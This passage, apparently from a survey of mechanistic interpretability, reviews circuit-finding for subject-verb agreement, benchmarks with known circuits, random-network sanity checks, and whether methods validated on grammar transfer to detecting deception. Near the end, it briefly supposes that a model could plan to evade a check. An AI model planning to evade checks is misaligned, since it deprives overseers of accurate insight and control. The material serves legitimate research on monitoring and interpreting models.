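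The head seems to carry grammatical number along a single direction. DAS found a direction with a necessity of 71%, compared with 67% for the whole head. DAS can greatly exaggerate effects, but here the direction's effect was only slightly larger than the whole head's, and the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

Ablating the full circuit reduced the model's preference for the right verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. On the odds scale, the right verb went from about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, on average, to about twice as likely. Swapping the circuit's activations with those from the other sentence moved the preference to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

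These scores are close to the maximum possible with the components Yao and colleagues considered, which were this head, the neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, and the neurons at the last word in layers 14 and 15. Ablating all of these together gave a necessity of 83%, and swapping them gave a sufficiency of 88%. A second head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition carry some of the remaining signal. Yao and colleagues also left out the first MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions too broadly, but it may be where the model first computes whether the noun is plural.

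Yao and colleagues found the circuit on only one type of sentence, but it worked on others. The natural sentences came from Wikipedia, with beginnings such as "The origins of Imagism", and they wrote the versions with the opposite grammatical number by hand.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Across a subject relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 86% | 89% |
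| Across an object relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 76% | 80% |
| Simple ("The guard") | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new nouns, new verbs, added adjectives and an opening phrase such as "At the office". It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and after the swap the model still scored the original verb higher on average. The full model got these sentences right, so something outside the circuit must produce the correct verb. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last word work only after a noun. Adverbs often come before the verb in ordinary English, so the circuit is an incomplete description of how the model handles agreement.

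The researchers acknowledge that the circuit depends on their judgement. They chose some neurons by hand and decided which parts of the model to consider, and they say the circuit may not be the smallest or best one. Another team making reasonable choices could find a different circuit.

### How much the choices matter

The circuits that researchers have reported for agreement vary widely in size.

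| Source | Model | Parts | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70m | SAE features | Under 100 | Most of the behaviour |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70m | "Neurons", including MLP outputs | About 1,500 | Half of the behaviour |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | About 200 | Nearly all of the behaviour |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1b | MLP neurons and heads | 18 neurons, 1 head | 78% necessity, 83% sufficiency |
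| *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* | GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | 125 of 144 heads | 80% accuracy (whole model 100%) |

These figures do not contradict one another, because they come from different models and sentences. The prompts in the GPT-2 study also varied tense and negation. But part of the gap between one head and 125 comes from the difference in tests. Yao and colleagues disabled their circuit and left everything else running, which shows how much of the information about grammatical number passes through it. The GPT-2 study replaced every head outside the circuit with its activation from a randomly chosen prompt, so the heads in the circuit had to carry number and also do everything else the prediction needs. A model could easily have one head that carries number and a hundred others that it needs to work properly.

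Even the same method applied to the same model can find different circuits when the sample of sentences changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested attribution patching and several variants on three tasks, including agreement. They drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from the same dataset and looked for a circuit on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap across all tasks and three models was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

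Part of this variation comes from the model. On GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of individual connections on the two tasks other than agreement. A connection's effect typically varied from one sentence to the next by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. Small differences in average scores then produce different circuits when a method keeps the highest-scoring connections.

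Agreement looked like the most stable task when Méloux and colleagues changed the method instead of the data. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, they compared circuits from seven settings with a typical circuit for each task. The lowest overlap with the typical circuit was 0.53 for agreement, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the other two tasks. However, all seven agreement circuits poorly reproduced the model's behaviour, giving a different output from the whole model on 73% to 76% of inputs.

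A high overlap between circuits can misleadingly suggest a shared mechanism when many heads have tied scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs and asked whether an ordinary model used the same attention heads as one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Many heads had tied scores. When ties were settled by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models, the overlap between the ten top-scoring heads in each model was 0.666. When Sheng and Fu settled the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

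Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled data is at least 0.8. Sheng and Fu's results show why a fixed threshold isn't enough. When they repeatedly extracted a circuit from the same model, one measure of overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend reporting a random baseline, the extraction rule and how ties are broken. None of their experiments involved grammatical agreement, but the problem could arise in any comparison of top-scoring parts.

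### What agreement between methods proves

If two methods find the same circuit, the result probably isn't a quirk of either one, and the evidence is stronger the more the methods differ. Yao and colleagues checked RelP against integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. This is good evidence that the circuit did not come from the way RelP simplifies the model. But both methods follow gradients of the same verb preference on the same sentences, so the check can't reveal errors that come from using those gradients or those sentences.

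The methods also agree less about lower-ranked neurons. Yao and colleagues tried a version of RelP that gives neurons credit for effects that pass through later MLPs. It shared 42 of the top 50 neurons with the original, but only 356 of the top 1,024. The strongest neurons are fairly consistent between the two versions, but the boundary of the circuit depends on the method.

Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all found parts of the model that register number at the subject and later parts that promote a verb form at the end. Any transformer that gets subject-verb agreement right has to do something like this, because number is first visible at the subject and the verb is chosen at the last word. The methods' results would therefore overlap to some extent whatever the mechanism. Only the details can distinguish one mechanism from another, and the results differ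 most in those details.

A good faithfulness score doesn't show which details of a circuit are right, either. Sheng and Fu cite work that found several quite different circuits for the same task in one model, each of which reproduced the behaviour. Tests on models with a known mechanism show that a worse circuit can even score higher on faithfulness than a better one.

The studies by Marks, Arora and Yao and their colleagues can also miss the parts of the model that work out which noun is the subject, which is the hard part of agreement, because their minimal pairs change only the subject's number. If a part identifies the subject and responds in the same way whether it is singular or plural, its activation is identical in both sentences, so swapping it has no effect and its indirect effect is exactly zero. Mean ablation doesn't help much when all the sentences come from one template, because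 the subject is always in the same place and the average preserves that information. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so it attributes no effect to a part that works by directing a head towards the right noun.

These methods could therefore agree perfectly on how number information passes from the subject to the verb, yet all fail to show how the model finds the subject. For example, Yao and colleagues specify which word is the subject when they intervene, and nothing in the 18-neuron circuit explains why the head attends to "guard" rather than "doctors".

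Different minimal pairs could test this. After "The bankers near the officer" the right verb is "smile", and after "The bankers knew the officer" it is "smiles". The two differ only in "near" and "knew", but this changes the subject of the next verb from "bankers" to "officer". Swapping activations between them could reveal which parts of the model identify the subject. None of the three studies used such pairs.

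## How do methods fare when the mechanism, or its absence, is known by construction?

Researchers can't learn from grammar how a network computes agreement, so to test whether a method identifies mechanisms correctly, they have to build networks in which they already know whether there is a mechanism and what it is. They can choose an algorithm, put it into a network and see whether the method recovers it. They can also give a network random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and see whether the method produces a finding anyway.

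### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with only operations that transformer layers can carry out. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others pick out a set of positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

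The main example is a program called frac_prevs, which gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each token as "x" (1) or not (0), then averages the marks up to the current position.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first builds a graph of the program and lists the values that each variable can take. It then builds each step separately. The marking step becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, mapping "x" to 1 and everything else to 0. The averaging step becomes an attention head that gives equal weight to the current token and every earlier one. At the last position in the table, each of the four tokens gets a weight of 1/4, so the head computes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

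Next, Tracr puts the pieces in order. Its transformers always begin with an attention layer, but the marking has to come before the averaging, so the first attention layer does nothing. The last MLP also does nothing. Each variable gets its own place in the 14-number residual stream. Twelve of the numbers describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

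Testers now know the correct mechanism as well as the correct output. A circuit-finding method should return one MLP and one attention head. An intervention that changes the mark on "c" from 0 to 1 should raise the last output from 1/2 to 3/4.

Compiled models look very different from networks that learn from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that its features never share space in the activations, whereas features in ordinary networks seem to. Lindner and colleagues can compress a compiled model into a smaller residual stream, but the parts that do nothing remain exactly zero. A method could do well on such a model just by discarding everything that is zero, which would not help with a trained network.

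### Training a network to follow a plan

Gupta and colleagues therefore use compiled models only as plans for training other models. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers that they trained to follow known plans. For 85 of them, the plan is a compiled RASP program. For the remaining one, it is a simplified circuit for predicting that Ben gave a book to Anna, the task on which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP.

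The researchers assign each working part of the plan to a part of a new network, which also has spare attention heads. They then train the new network towards three goals:

- It should give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- When the researchers copy an assigned part's activation from a run on another input, the output should change as it would in the plan. For frac_prevs, the input "c a" gives 0 and 0. If the marks come from "x a" instead, the output should become 1 and 1/2, although the input contains no "x".
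- When they copy an unassigned part's activation from another input, the output should stay the same.

An earlier training method had only the first two goals, and Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned parts of its networks did some of the computation. They trained their 16 main models with all three goals until every swap on the validation data gave the right output.

InterpBench models behave more like ordinary networks than compiled models do. Gupta and colleagues used a circuit-finding method to remove parts of each network at different levels of strictness, and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for InterpBench models correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

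Even so, the planned circuit does not fully describe what the trained network does. When Gupta and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at average values, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The frac_prevs model did much worse, with none of its outputs within 0.05 of the right fraction and only 84% within 0.25. A likely reason is that training had changed unassigned parts one at a time, never all together. The planned circuit can therefore do badly on a faithfulness test.

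Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare ways of finding circuits:

- ACDC tests connections one by one and drops those that make little difference to the output.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep, and an edge version learns which connections to keep.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections.
- EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients.

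The score was the chance that a method ranked a random connection from the planned circuit above a random one from outside it. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and the edge version of subnetwork probing was close behind. A random ACDC score from the 16 tasks was higher than a random EAP score 91% of the time and a random score for ordinary subnetwork probing 74% of the time. Earlier tests on a few tasks had not shown a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the larger set of known circuits helped.

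EAP's poor result is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models are very small, possibly because they trained the models until the swaps worked perfectly. They regard InterpBench as a worst case because they think a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. But if EAP fails because this training shrinks the gradients, it might do better on a model with larger gradients.

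### When the worse circuit gets the better score

When the correct circuit is unknown, researchers usually choose between candidates by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this criterion picks the worse circuit.

They compared pairs of circuits of the same size in the same model, replacing the signals on every connection outside the circuit with values from another prompt. On 100 prompts they measured faithfulness $F$, here the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the whole model's. On another 100 they measured $Q$, the share of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. (For one task, $Q$ was the share of correct answers.) They call a pair misranked when the better circuit $B$ and the worse circuit $W$ satisfy

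$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Four of the tasks used ordinary language models with circuits that people had already studied: choosing the right name, completing a range of years, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. Ten more came from InterpBench.

They first took the known or published circuit for each task, without using a circuit-finding method, replaced some of its components with others from outside the circuit, and compared the altered circuits with one another. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the ordinary models, depending on the task, and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

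Measuring faithfulness by replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros was much less reliable. One InterpBench model swaps neighbouring items in a list. When Geng and colleagues compared its planned circuit with altered versions, faithfulness misranked 72% of the pairs. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher matched the whole model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the one ranked lower.

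Geng and colleagues then ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. The table shows the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the worse circuit.

| Method | Ordinary models, values from other prompts | Ordinary models, averages | Ordinary models, zeros | InterpBench, values from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
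| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) |

Picking at random would misrank at most half the pairs, so misranking rates above 40% are very poor. But the losses are mostly small. With 100 test prompts, a one-point difference is a single prompt, so some of these misrankings could be chance.

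Chance is a less plausible explanation for the larger losses. Geng and colleagues also tried two other measures of faithfulness. On the ordinary models, all three measures favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss was at least five points in 144 of those, or under 1% of all comparisons, so serious mistakes of this kind are uncommon, but using several measures does not prevent them.

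The results matter for agreement because researchers scored its feature and neuron circuits by fixing everything else at average values. That kind of replacement misranked 19% to 46% of the pairs on Geng and colleagues' ordinary models. None of their tasks involved agreement, so the rate for agreement could be different.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which then compute under conditions that never arise in normal use. For example, an attention head might need a steady signal from outside the circuit to attend to the right word. A circuit that is less disrupted by the replaced signals can score higher than one that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

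They tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs, chosen so that the loss was at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. For each pair, they put back some of the whole model's signals, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the better circuit then scored higher. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also worked on new prompts. They succeeded on 96 of the 100 pairs.

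Restoring about 80% of the signal groups was enough to correct the ranking in 92 pairs, which is unsurprising because it removes most of the distortion. Restoring only about 5% was enough in 60 pairs, typically by changing the inputs to a single component, which shows that the replaced signals can decide which circuit scores higher. But many small changes might reverse the order of two circuits with nearly equal scores. To know whether restoring signals makes rankings more accurate in general, we would also need to know how often the same search makes a correct ranking wrong.

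Geng and colleagues don't propose the restored score as a replacement for faithfulness, because the restored signals may give the circuit information that it could not have computed. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. $Q$ comes from runs with replaced signals, so distortion could also affect the judgement of which circuit is better.

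### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

Even a correct circuit only lists parts, and someone still has to work out what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave this job to language models. They tested them on 84 InterpBench models with 163 working parts in total. Circuits from well-known papers would have been a poor test because the language models might have remembered the published answers.

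Each language model worked as an agent that could write and run code. It received the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each part, it looked at the activations, proposed a role and designed an intervention to test the proposal, with up to three attempts. It then gave the part one of five labels and described both the part's role and the task the whole circuit performed. For frac_prevs, the right labels are "indicator" for the MLP and "aggregator" for the attention head.

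| Language model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the label "mapper" would be right for 44% of the parts, so the label scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents got only a little over half the available marks. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests in a sample that people checked, but nearly half its code failed to run. Newer models' code would probably fail less often.

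A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent learned it from the mechanism. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the three stronger models lost only 4 to 7 percentage points on labels, though Gemini lost 14 points on naming the task. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It named the task correctly as often as their own agent did with the same language model, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and used only the examples. The tasks are so simple that an agent can often guess what a part does from the network's overall behaviour.

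The agents' results on InterpBench were a poor guide to their performance on an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues asked three of them to explain ten parts of Llama 3 8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best description score on InterpBench, got only one right, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The sample is small, and the reference answers are less certain than InterpBench's because they came from the researchers' own interventions.

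### Several right answers for one network

Scoring a method against a planned circuit assumes that every other circuit is wrong. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 in either case.

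Méloux and colleagues first listed all the possible circuits and found many that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each of these circuits had several consistent accounts of which logical step each neuron performed. Then they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as its steps should. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the same network perfectly, each in several places.

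These explanations contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them, but each gets a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Finding out how the network actually reaches its answer requires stricter criteria, or several criteria that an explanation must meet together.

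Geng and colleagues' results point to a similar problem in InterpBench. In all ten of its models, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the whole model's answers at least as often, on average, as the planned circuit did. In one model, they matched 100% of the answers, compared with 97.8% for the planned circuit. This is partly because the comparison allowed large circuits. To test the planned circuits, Geng and colleagues had to include every connection leaving a working part, which in one case increased the number of connections from 30 to 587. Still, a researcher could not have identified the planned circuit from the models' answers alone.

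### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights also provides a known answer, because it contains no learned mechanism. In the best-known test of this kind, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined attribution methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. They found that some of these methods depended on neither the model nor the data it had learned from. They compared such methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

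The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of the tests. In one, the researchers randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and checked whether the highlighted picture changed. SmoothGrad's picture changed a great deal, but gradient-times-input's showed the outline of a bird throughout.

In the other test, they trained a network on random labels, so it could learn nothing useful about the images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still produced sensible-looking highlights for a handwritten zero, although the network recognised digits no better than chance. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests. A numerical comparison sometimes detected a change between pictures that looked alike, so judging by eye made some methods seem less sensitive to the model than they were.

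Gradient-times-input can fail when a digit is drawn on a black background and black has the value 0. Every background pixel then scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out even in a random network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each sampled feature based on texts that activated it. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

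The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring procedure does not always produce high scores.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word. In the random models, features mostly responded to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, because a description such as "the word 'keys'" can be accurate and score highly. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that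 SAEs miss it.

Interventions can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing, as the DAS results on random models showed. DAS can only look for directions, which limits its ability to find structure that isn't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit and allows any function to be used to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm.

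Suppose the activations at some layer are different for every input. A complicated enough function could work out the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set the activations to whatever values make the network give the algorithm's answer. The intervention would then succeed every time, but because the function, not the network, ran the algorithm.

Allowing only straight directions avoids this, but it assumes that networks store information that way. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, the restricted search will miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a function to allow, so a successful match means little without independent reason to believe that the network stores information in the assumed form.

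### Is a positive result on a random network always an error?

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on one may be giving a correct account of the structure that passes through. Suppose each word's starting activations $x$ are a mixture of a few active features out of a large set, so that $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

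$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active but in new directions, so an SAE could still find them. In experiments on artificial data and word vectors, passing the inputs through a small random nonlinear network even seemed to make this structure easier to find. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result on transformers this explains.

On this view, a feature labelled "keys" in a random network is a correct finding, but it would be wrong to count it as something the network had learned. The same applies to a probe that predicts whether a noun is singular or plural from a random network's activations, since they may contain that information.

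It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a method finds more in the trained network than in random ones than to expect it to find nothing in the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reported that a probe could detect sentiment in a random BERT, proposes a statistical test along these lines. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes $B$ copies with fresh random weights, applies the same method to each, and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

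$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

The paper's experiments use 20 copies, so a trained network that beats all of them gets a p-value of $1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well as the trained network, the p-value is $2/21$, or about 0.095, which is not significant.

Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random copies at the middle layers. This fits earlier work, in which those layers gave the best results for parts of speech.

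The original salmon result arose because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them, and testing all 12 layers of BERT raises the same issue. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004, which the test cannot reach with fewer than 239 copies, and it used only 20. The sentiment result also doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially as the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

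The paper calls beating random networks a very low bar. Even when a network contains real structure, a method can give one of several incompatible explanations of it. The paper therefore asks researchers to specify in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is. If several circuits answer the questions equally well, researchers should report all of them.

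The choice of random network also matters, and for agreement it could decide the outcome. Heap and colleagues randomised some models completely but kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, in others. The trained embedding for "keys" may already record that the word is plural, and random layers could pass that information on. A probe at "keys" might then do no better on the trained network than on the random one, even though the trained network uses the information. A better place to compare them is at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", just before the verb. A network that has learned agreement favours the number of "keys" over that of "cabinet" there, and nothing in a random network would make it do so.

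## When does success on one behaviour say anything about another?

Suppose an interpretability method finds a model's representation of grammatical number, does badly on arbitrary labels, as it should, and finds nothing comparable in random networks. All of this evidence comes from grammar, so anyone who wants to use the method to look for deception still has to infer that it will work there. The strength of that inference depends on how much they want to conclude and on whether grammatical number and deception are alike in the ways that affect how well the method works.

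### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion we could draw about another behaviour is that the method does better than guessing on it. A stronger one is that method A is still better than method B. The strongest is that a stated error rate still holds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing is right 50% of the time and that on agreement A is right 95% of the time and B 90%. On another behaviour, A is right 70% of the time and B 75%. Both methods still work, but someone who chose A for its results on agreement chose the worse one, and A's error rate is 30% instead of 5%. A method keeps working as long as the new behaviour leaves it above chance. It keeps its lead only if the new behaviour doesn't hurt it much more than its rival. For the error rate to hold, the change of behaviour must make almost no difference. (A ranking can also survive when neither method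 works, but then it is of no use.)

Engineers deal with the same problem by stating the range over which they calibrated an instrument. If a bathroom scale is accurate to half a kilogram for every test weight between 40 and 120 kg, we can safely assume the same accuracy at 71 kg, even if nobody tested that exact weight. Outside that range, the scale will probably still distinguish a 20 kg suitcase from a lighter one, but half-kilogram accuracy is a guess, and the scale will show zero for a letter.

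Subject-verb agreement and deception can't be placed on a single line, as weights can, so it is harder to tell whether a method tested on one will work on the other. Grammatical number has two values and is usually visible at one word, while deception may depend on a whole conversation, and nobody knows whether models store it in a similar way. Success may not carry over even to a harder version of the same test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could interpret single units of image-recognition networks. People did rapidly worse as the task became harder, and some units that were easy to interpret in the easy version were no longer easy to interpret in the harder ones.

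### How much a pass should change your mind

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a method works on deception. Suppose also that methods that work on deception pass a grammar test 95% of the time, and that the others pass it 60% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such methods, 300 work, and 285 of those pass. Of the 700 that don't work, 420 pass. The chance that a method that passed is one of the good ones is

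$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{285}{285+420} \approx 40\%$$

Of the 295 methods that fail the test, only 15 work, so a failure lowers the chance that a method works from 30% to about 5%. A failure here is much more informative than a pass, because most of the bad methods also pass.

The table shows what happens with other pass rates. The starting chance is always 30%.

| Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
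|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |

The first three rows show the value of a stricter test. If only 5% of bad methods pass, a method that passes is almost certainly good. Control tasks, comparisons with random networks and sentences where a shortcut fails can all lower that percentage.

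The last three rows show what happens when good methods don't reliably pass. If they pass no more often than bad ones, the test is useless, and if they pass less often, failing is the better sign. For example, the tool that Anthropic used to describe Claude's internal state in English might accurately report a plan to evade a check but never mention that a noun is plural. A probe that averages activations over a long reply could detect deception but fail to locate one word. A test can also be strict about the wrong thing, like the measure from Arras and colleagues that allowed only the subject a positive score.

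More tests help if they are different enough. With the original pass rates, passing five independent tests would raise the chance to about 81%. Five agreement templates aren't independent, though, because a method that passes one by a shortcut will probably pass the others the same way. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods on a handful of very specific examples, whereas supervised learning models had to do well on dozens of datasets or more. They ask for dozens of diverse tasks and a statement of where the method applies. They also count tests with a well-understood ground truth as evidence, provided the setting is realistic.

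### What has to stay the same

The bad methods that pass are the ones that succeed on grammar for a reason that doesn't carry over. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use ideas from causal inference to say what it would take to rule such reasons out. They want researchers to specify three things:

- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a probe, this is how well the activations predict the subject's number. For an intervention, it is how far the choice of verb moves.
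- The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher is allowed to make, such as swapping activations between the two sentences of a minimal pair.
- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. If the subject is the first noun in every test sentence, "the model tracks the subject" and "the model tracks the first noun" are in the same class.

The last of these matters most for transfer, because explanations in the same class can make different predictions about the next behaviour. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody could tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them repeatedly, but they could with a magnet.

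Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need. A probe supports weaker claims than an intervention does, and even if an intervention makes a model refuse harmful requests more often on average, that doesn't show it would have changed the answer to a particular prompt. In a pilot study, they checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure counts ambiguous wording, and they don't take it to mean that half the findings are wrong.

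Whether success carries over depends on what the method is used for as well as on the behaviour. A method can sort sentences into two classes if it recovers a concept in a form that a linear boundary can separate, even if other concepts are mixed in. To edit a single piece of knowledge, it has to separate that piece from everything else. A method that detects grammatical number perfectly may therefore be unable to edit it, let alone edit anything about deception.

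Joshi and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports stronger conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the real target. That seems right, but only as a matter of degree, since the pass in the example above ruled nothing out and still made a difference of ten percentage points. A larger gap in their account is that they don't say how to tell in advance which effects will carry over. A theory called transportability addresses this problem, but they list as a research question how to use it to predict where an edit to a model will generalise.

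Going from agreement in Pythia to deception in Claude changes the model too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it could mean for a mechanism found in one model to exist in another, and suggests five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond:

- function: some part of each model does the same job;
- position: the parts are in similar places, such as the middle layers;
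- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
- relation: they interact with other parts in similar ways;
- configuration: they occupy similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. At every size, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve, fitted to training time alone, explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. In larger models these heads appeared earlier and became stronger. Their position was much less consistent. This is an easy case, since the models share a design and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't prove what they do. The results still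 fit the changes of leading head that Yao and colleagues saw for agreement.

If different models perform the same functions in different places, a method that searches the whole network is more likely to work on another model than a probe tuned for layer 8.

Different behaviours in one model may also share parts. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) ranked the attention heads of a 66-billion-parameter model by their importance to each of several tasks. The rankings correlated positively for every pair of tasks, though apparently less for pairs that included a long reading-comprehension task that needs common sense. Some overlap would occur if certain heads were needed for almost everything, so the correlations are weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

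### How methods do on several ordinary tasks

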